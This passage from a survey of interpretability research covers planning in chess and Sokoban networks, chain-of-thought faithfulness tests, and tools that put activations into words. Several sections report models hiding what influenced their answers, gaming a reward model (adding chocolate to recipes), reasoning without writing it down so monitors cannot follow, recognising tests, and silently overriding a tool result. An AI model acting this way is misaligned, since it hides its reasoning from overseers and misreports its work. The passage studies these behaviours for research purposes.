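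The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output was wrong. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, and the look-ahead still worked. The probe, for example, reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

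Most of the right moves were checks or captures, often with a sacrifice, but in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers increasingly favour safe play. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their view that a preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. But in a general set of puzzles, the same change also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it may work partly by making the network play riskier moves in general.

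### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move would do. Its three layers run three times before every move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

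The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations at one square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. They did the same for the player's path. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions formed routes that seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

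Bush and colleagues tested whether the network followed these routes by designing levels with a short and a long way to the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then took the longer path in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed the box the longer way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors had the same effect about 30% of the time for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

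In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then read the plan without probes in a network of the same design. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a channel, which has one value for every square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. One, for example, is active wherever a box will move right.

Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop. Changing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for probes from earlier work. For the player's own movement, changing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes. The researchers explain that the probes had also relied on channels that were correlated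 with the plan but didn't affect it.

Because the plan was in individual channels, they could read how the network builds it from the weights between them:

1. The first layers mark a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. If the "box moves right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right. Other weights extend routes backwards from targets or turn corners.
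3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Interventions supported this interpretation. When the researchers deleted the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. That is only one level, but it shows that the explanation could guide a useful change to the network.

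The weights also show that the network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to its target first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Training slightly penalizes each move, but the plan channels don't seem to represent that penalty. The researchers found the same main structures in four other trained networks, but they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels and describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

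### What carries over to language models

These explanations were possible partly because the researchers knew exactly what each task required and could generate as many examples as they wanted. For modular addition, they could check every possible input. They also had good candidates for the algorithm, since backward chaining and searching from both ends are standard methods in computer science. Pizza was not a known algorithm, but the predictions based on Clock were precise enough for Zhong and colleagues to notice when a network didn't match them.

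The design of the game players also helped. Leela and the Sokoban network keep separate activations for each square, so researchers could guess where to look for a future move. They have no comparable guide to where a language model represents Texas. Current language models are also far larger than Leela, and researchers have found only parts of even Leela's look-ahead mechanism.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, explanations of language models usually cover simpler algorithms than the Sokoban network's, even though language models are more complex. Lindsey and colleagues' explanations of Claude also apply only to the prompts they examined, whereas the Sokoban explanation comes from weights that the network uses on every level of the game.

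There is some evidence that language models plan. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues, who could partly read upcoming words from a language model's earlier activations but didn't focus on whether the model used that information. The rhyme experiments in Claude went further, because changing the planned word changed the line. This shows that the plan affects what the model writes, but not what procedure produced the plan.

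A language model may not have a single procedure to find. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. They also cite Halawi and colleagues, who found that when the prompt gave false examples, language models' middle layers contained the right answer but their late layers replaced it. As in Leela, finding the correct computation would not have been enough to predict the output.

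The small networks are still a useful source of hypotheses. The tree network stores partial results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, and Brinkmann and colleagues suggest this may be why adding meaningless tokens can improve language models. The same mechanism might explain why Gemini 3 Pro answered more of Greenblatt's questions correctly when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. To test this, researchers could take an open model that shows the same improvement and swap its activations at the filler tokens between two questions. If the model stores partial results there, some of its answers should change.

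## Explanations given in words

Somebody has to put a probe's direction, a feature or a set of weights into words before it explains anything. Two kinds of explanation are already in words: the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer, and the sentences that a second model writes about the first model's activations. Both are easy to read and so easy to believe. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was clear but described a method that Claude hadn't used.

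### Planting a hint

A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once as usual and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Biases like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The written reasoning almost never mentioned the bias, and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

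Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that companies had trained to reason at length. Across six kinds of hint, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

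These results show that a chain of thought can omit a cause of the model's answer, but they don't show that its steps are useless. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without working anything out, but on a harder task it may have to write down how it uses the information. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Von Arx and Deng, who found that chains of thought can be more faithful on more difficult tasks.

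### Cutting and altering steps

A chain of thought can also contain steps that had no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues changed the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too:

- They cut the chain off partway and made the model answer immediately.
- They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
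- They reworded the steps, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced the steps with meaningless filler of the same length, in case the extra tokens alone were helping.

Removing the written reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on some sets of questions, but more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

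A chain of thought may be accurate even if these changes don't affect the answer. For example, a model that writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" may have gone through the same two steps internally before writing anything. The text would then describe the process correctly, but cutting it wouldn't change the answer. Conversely, cutting text that doesn't describe the process may change the answer, because a model may need the text for reasons unrelated to its meaning, as when filler numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro.

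Some written steps clearly do part of the work, though, since they protected Claude's maths accuracy when Gurnee and colleagues removed lens directions.

### Which sentences affect which

Researchers have also tried to measure the effect of each sentence separately. The most direct way is resampling, in which the model continues many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it, and the researcher compares the final answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* and found that sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have the largest effect.

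Resampling takes a lot of compute, since generating 100 continuations for each sentence in a 100-sentence chain would require 10,000 solutions. *Thought Anchors* therefore also includes a method that needs less compute. It hides one sentence, runs the model once over the rest of the existing chain, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change at every token of each later sentence.

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combined such scores into a graph. Its nodes are pieces of text, not features as in the graphs from Anthropic. Suppose the prompt says "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pens" and "She gives away 6", and the model writes "She starts with 36" and then "She has 30 left". With invented numbers, the direct influences might be:

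| Influence on | "3 boxes of 12 pens" | "gives away 6" | "starts with 36" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with 36" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "has 30 left" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Many earlier methods counted only the prompt's direct influence, which would make the gift look three times as important as the boxes. But the boxes also influence the answer through the written step. Including that path gives the boxes 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the gift 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. For longer chains, Walker and Ewetz add up all the paths with the same matrix sum that Ameisen and colleagues used to prune their feature graphs. On models with 3 to 8 billion weights, their method improved the faithfulness of these attributions by up to 40% on average.

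The graph depends on strong assumptions. Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero because they would make the totals unstable, so a sentence that discouraged a later step disappears from the explanation. They also assume that influence adds linearly, and they describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a reading of the model's internal computation.

AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues published in June 2026, estimates the influence of every sentence on every later one:

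1. Remove one sentence from the prompt or the chain.
2. Run the model over what remains, and record the average log probability it gives to the tokens of each later sentence.
3. Repeat for every sentence, then fit a linear model to the results.

For sentence $t$, the linear model is

$$\text{average log probability of } t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{j<t} \beta_{j,t}\, I_j$$

where $I_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. When the researcher removes only one sentence at a time, $\beta_{j,t}$ is essentially the drop in log probability that follows from removing $j$. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of sentences.

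Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic problems, using four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. They judged the scores by how well those scores predicted changes in the model's behaviour when text was missing. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT outperformed the masking method from *Thought Anchors* by up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model, and asking a model which steps mattered by up to 70% to 165%.

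The scores can still mislead. If the number 36 appears in two sentences of the chain, removing either one may change very little, so both get low scores even though the model needs one of them. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of sentences, but a linear model can't represent the fact that either sentence is enough. And because the method measures the probability of one exact wording, a sentence that introduces the name "Ana" may score highly just because later sentences repeat the name.

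All of these methods trace how written text affects other written text. They can't find a cause that the model never wrote down, so hint tests are still necessary.

### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Companies also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. A chain doesn't have to be complete for this purpose, as long as a monitor can find the relevant evidence in it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

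Nine months later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI described tests in which a second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers had changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to decide whether the change had affected Astra's answer. At most chain lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

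Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed on several tasks when the chains were longer, but it remained on a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it, much like the rationalisations Turpin and colleagues had found three years earlier. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so readers could sometimes learn of it from the answer when the chain of thought left it out.

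In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It said the finding came from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring. But the system card also reports lower scores in the tests above, which did not ask for this. Fortune (2026) reported another possible cause, the repeated use of some layers, which Raschka also discusses.

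Anthropic has seen a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the team's shift towards tools that monitor activations directly. Even a perfect test of a model's chain of thought can't be used when the model doesn't write one.

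### Training a model to describe activations

Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues used to find a representation of John Lennon in an activation, relies on a language model's existing ability to put its activations into words. Training makes a model much better at this, but it requires activations already paired with correct descriptions, and no one can write those descriptions by looking at the activations' numbers.

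In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a model to answer questions about another copy's activations. They gave the first copy an instruction, such as to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, and collected activations from the conversation that followed. They then gave the second copy these activations and a question about the assistant's behaviour. Because they had written the instruction, they knew the right answer and could train the second copy to give it.

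Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, into which the researchers insert the activations. It learns to answer LatentQA's questions, perform yes-or-no classification tasks, and predict the text just before or after an activation. The prediction task needs no human labels, since any document supplies the answers. The researchers used four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and training took about a million examples.

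An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang et al., 2025) addresses this with an encoder, which reduces the activations to a few concepts from a learned list, and a decoder, which has to answer from those concepts alone. A person can then check which concepts the decoder had available.

With all three systems, a researcher has to know what to ask. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text. Training minimises

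$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild an activation from a short list of features, whereas this system has to rebuild it from English.

Starting from plain copies of the model led to nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text before each activation, focusing on the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to closer reconstructions, which raised the share explained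 to 60% to 80%.

On the rhyme about the carrot, a verbalizer trained on Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit" at the end of the first line, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in an earlier Claude model. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

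### Fluent and wrong

The training objective does not require descriptions to be true. If the verbalizer always wrote about kings when the activation came from a recipe, and the reconstructor learned to turn text about kings back into recipe activations, the score would be just as good. To keep the words close to their normal meanings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial summaries and on a penalty that limits how far training can change the verbalizer.

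They also tested for a hidden code by shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the system doesn't depend much on exact wording. But a consistent falsehood would survive translation, so this test can't show that the descriptions are true.

Some claims are easy to check because they concern the text the model had read. In a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but wrongly said that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual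 errors.

None of this directly tests the most important claims, which are about what the model was thinking. Seeing such a claim repeated across neighbouring activations is also weaker evidence that it is true, because those activations contain much of the same information and a verbalizer could draw the same wrong conclusion from each of them.

More training doesn't reliably fix the problem. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. One proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, limits this increase. It trains the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. Bazzani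 and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. All scores improved early in training, but some fell when training continued.

A good reconstruction can also mislead readers about what the model uses. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that changing a claim may affect the reconstructor much more than the original model, or the reverse. Similarly, a probe can succeed at decoding information that a causal test would show the model does not use.

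### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

A more serious objection is that the translator may work out the answer itself. The activation at the end of the Dallas prompt probably contains information about the word "Dallas". A translator that recovers this word can infer "Texas", because it is a copy of a model that can place Dallas in Texas. Its explanation would then include Texas even if the original model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

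*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for when an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that. A language model that reads only the prompt is the obvious baseline, and it serves the same purpose as Garg's floor for probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests, so they use those tests to compare autoencoders with each other, not to show that reading activations has an advantage.

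The objection also applies to some of their evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They translated 50 activations from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of these ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. When they made the test prompts more realistic, the rate on the tests fell or stayed the same. But the same pattern would appear if the translator, rather than Claude, inferred that the prompt looked like a test.

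Changing the activations without changing the prompt gives better evidence. When the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to Claude's activations, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned tests more often, and when they subtracted it, the descriptions mentioned tests less often. This shows that the verbalizer responds to that direction, but not how much of the direction was there before the researchers intervened.

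Researchers can also use a known-answer model, trained to have a secret that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents. Using the autoencoder's descriptions, an AI agent could find the cause of the odd behavior without access to the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

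Even this test is inconclusive. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the model being tested, so its weights also contained the secret. The verbalizer may have detected a suspicious recipe and drawn the explanation from those weights. Such an explanation would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the model's computation involved the scoring system when it added the chocolate. A verbalizer made from a version of Haiku without the secret would be a useful control.

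*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that activation oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts when their training activations come from a model that has learned to keep a word secret. The paper compares oracles that differ only in which version of Qwen3-8B supplied those activations.

The phrasing of questions is another source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own question-answering models by about 10% in either direction. To reduce the effect of option order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results.

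### Editing the description

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by changing it. In the rhyme example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the original one:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

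Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked cleanly only about half the time.

This is weaker evidence for the description than it may seem, because a push towards "mouse" could make Claude write about a mouse whether or not it had been planning to write about a rabbit. The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

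A second experiment avoids the problem of simply promoting a word. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation there. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so its effect probably went through Claude's representation of the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

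Audits of new models now use internal readouts on a larger scale, usually without testing each readout by intervention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Measuring that change would require comparing behaviour with and without the awareness, because the judge's score shows only a plausible connection between a readout and an action.

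### Compared with feature lists

| | Chain of thought | Description of an activation | Feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Whatever the model writes down | Whatever the translator can put into words, at one token and layer | Properties that have a feature in the dictionary |
| Cost of use | Almost none, as it comes with the answer | About 500 tokens of text per activation | Low for a list of active features, but an hour or two of expert time for a graph |
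| Main checks | Plant hints, alter or remove steps | Compare with a prompt-only reader, use known-answer models, edit the text | Suppress or swap features, trace their inputs |

Descriptions can express more than a feature list because they can connect several ideas in a sentence. They also don't need a person to work out what each feature means, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes as the slowest and least reliable part of using sparse autoencoders. Some information may be impossible to put into words, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't describe its own hidden trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

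Producing descriptions also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per activation, translating a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Activation Oracles take less compute to train. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 chip-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90, on a newer chip, for one with 70 billion. Probes and sparse autoencoders need little enough compute to run on many more tokens.

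Feature lists are easier to check than a verbalizer's descriptions. A sparse autoencoder computes each feature with a simple formula, so a researcher can see which direction in the activation produced it. The verbalizer is a whole language model, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. Its descriptions also cover only one point in the computation, so they don't show what produced the information or what later layers do with it.

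Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both written descriptions and an attribution graph to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. The right answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already calculated 491 before it called the tool. The attribution graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and that they influenced the final answer more than the features for the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

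## Judging a finished explanation

A reviewer who receives a finished explanation, whether it is a list of features, an algorithm or a paragraph of text, can ask five questions in this order:

1. Does it predict the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody used to build it?
2. Does it predict the results of interventions that nobody fitted it to?
3. How much of the behaviour does it cover?
4. Does it do better than a simpler rival and a random baseline?
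5. Would another method find the same thing?

Testing an explanation on new prompts takes little work, while applying a second method can take as much work as a separate project. There is no need to run the later tests on an explanation that fails on new prompts.

### New inputs and new interventions

Researchers often find a circuit using sentences built from one template, so the circuit may fit only that template. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that even the well-known circuit for filling in "Mary" in GPT-2 Small can fail systematically on harmless inputs. One safeguard is to keep some test cases secret. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose private test set for this task uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

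New interventions are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them. Mueller and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and hypothesised that a model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the right answer is D, the fourth of options A to D, in the base question, and X, the second of options W to Z, in the source question. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer B to the base question, but copying the letter should make it answer X.

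### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used three criteria to judge the circuit of 26 attention heads that they proposed as an explanation of the "Mary" task. Here $M$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the score on the task when only the components in $C$ work normally. The researcher replaces the activations of all other components, for example with their values on another prompt. The score might be how far the model ranks "Mary" above "John".

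Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the network's score. In Mueller and colleagues' version, it is

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole network, and 0 means that it does no better than having no working components. This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, because a circuit can reproduce the output without being the only route to it.

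Completeness tests for other routes. The researcher disables the same set of components $K$ in the circuit and in the whole network, and the two should still behave alike. For every choice of $K$ within the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which this difference is large:

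$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

Suppose a network has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from Dallas. Either route alone gives a score of 5, and with neither, the score is 0. A circuit with only the Texas route has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But if we disable that route in both the circuit and the network, the circuit scores 0 while the network still scores 5, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both routes is complete. Removing only the Texas route from it leaves the score at 5, but if we have already removed the direct route, removing the Texas route lowers the score to 0. The minimality test therefore has to consider sets of components.

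Researchers can easily inflate these scores. Many keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the circuit leaves out. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The reviewer judges an algorithm by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rather than faithfulness because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, exact causal abstraction is all or nothing. The reviewer should also check which inputs the IIA covers. Mueller and colleagues exclude examples that the model gets wrong, so their scores don't measure how it makes mistakes. If 60% of prompts remain after this filtering and the IIA is 90%, the evidence supports the algorithm on about 54% of the original prompts.

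### Random baselines and simpler rivals

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of statistical tests. To guard against similar mistakes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using the random-network baseline, already common for probes, with other interpretability methods too. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the method had found nothing real, the trained network would outscore all 20 only about once in 21 times, or just under 5%. Stricter baselines randomise only some layers or use a copy of the network from partway through training.

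An explanation can beat a random baseline and still be wrong. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 influential neurons in a small Qwen model that was choosing between two capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, and replacing them with their values from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The model needed these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried the information it used to choose between the capitals.

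Researchers should run the same tests on a simpler explanation. For the Dallas claim, the simpler explanation could be that the model memorised a table of cities and capitals. If this predicted 68% of the results and the two-step explanation predicted 70%, there would be little reason to believe in the extra step.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, p and q, is true. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is true and whether both are. Another is to check for "p but not q" and for "q but not p".

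The researchers first tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from algorithms didn't give a unique answer either. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR, and both reached an IIA of 100%. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons, not counting redundant ones.

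Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. These are toy networks, but the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

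Some of these explanations can be true together. If a network stores the same variable in two places, two explanations that locate it differently may both be right. Explanations that propose algorithms with different intermediate variables are harder to reconcile, especially if they predict different results for an untried intervention.

### Different circuits in language models

Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for one task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D, some other words and then A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training text and added a mixed condition. They ran an automatic circuit search three times in each condition for each model.

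The circuits for different bands do not appear to be specialised, although in the largest model they overlapped by only 36.6% on average. Overlap here is the share of connections in at least one circuit that were in both. Separate searches on the same band overlapped by only slightly more, 38.5%. Adding the connections found for only one band to those found in every condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Swapping activations between bands also worked at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

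The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of the sequences of more common words right, while circuits found on more common words got only 72% of the sequences of rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports less reassuring results for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale ran a circuit search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%,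 located it in late layers.

Differences in circuit size explain part of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in the choice of early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale also found that two circuits' errors coincided barely more often than chance would predict, and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because many of the circuits barely did the task. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest ones were right about half the time. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and pairs of them agreed on 92% of examples. Two circuits that accurate would agree on about 90% even if their errors were unrelated, so the 92% agreement doesn't show whether they work in the same way. A fairer comparison would include only circuits that pass a test of faithfulness.

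Yavuz found that separate subsets of a single group of neurons can each change a model's answer. In one question, the answer was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate was Simba, its main character. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". Across three small models, copying the activations of 12 neurons this way worked on 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the data.

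### What non-uniqueness means for a reviewer

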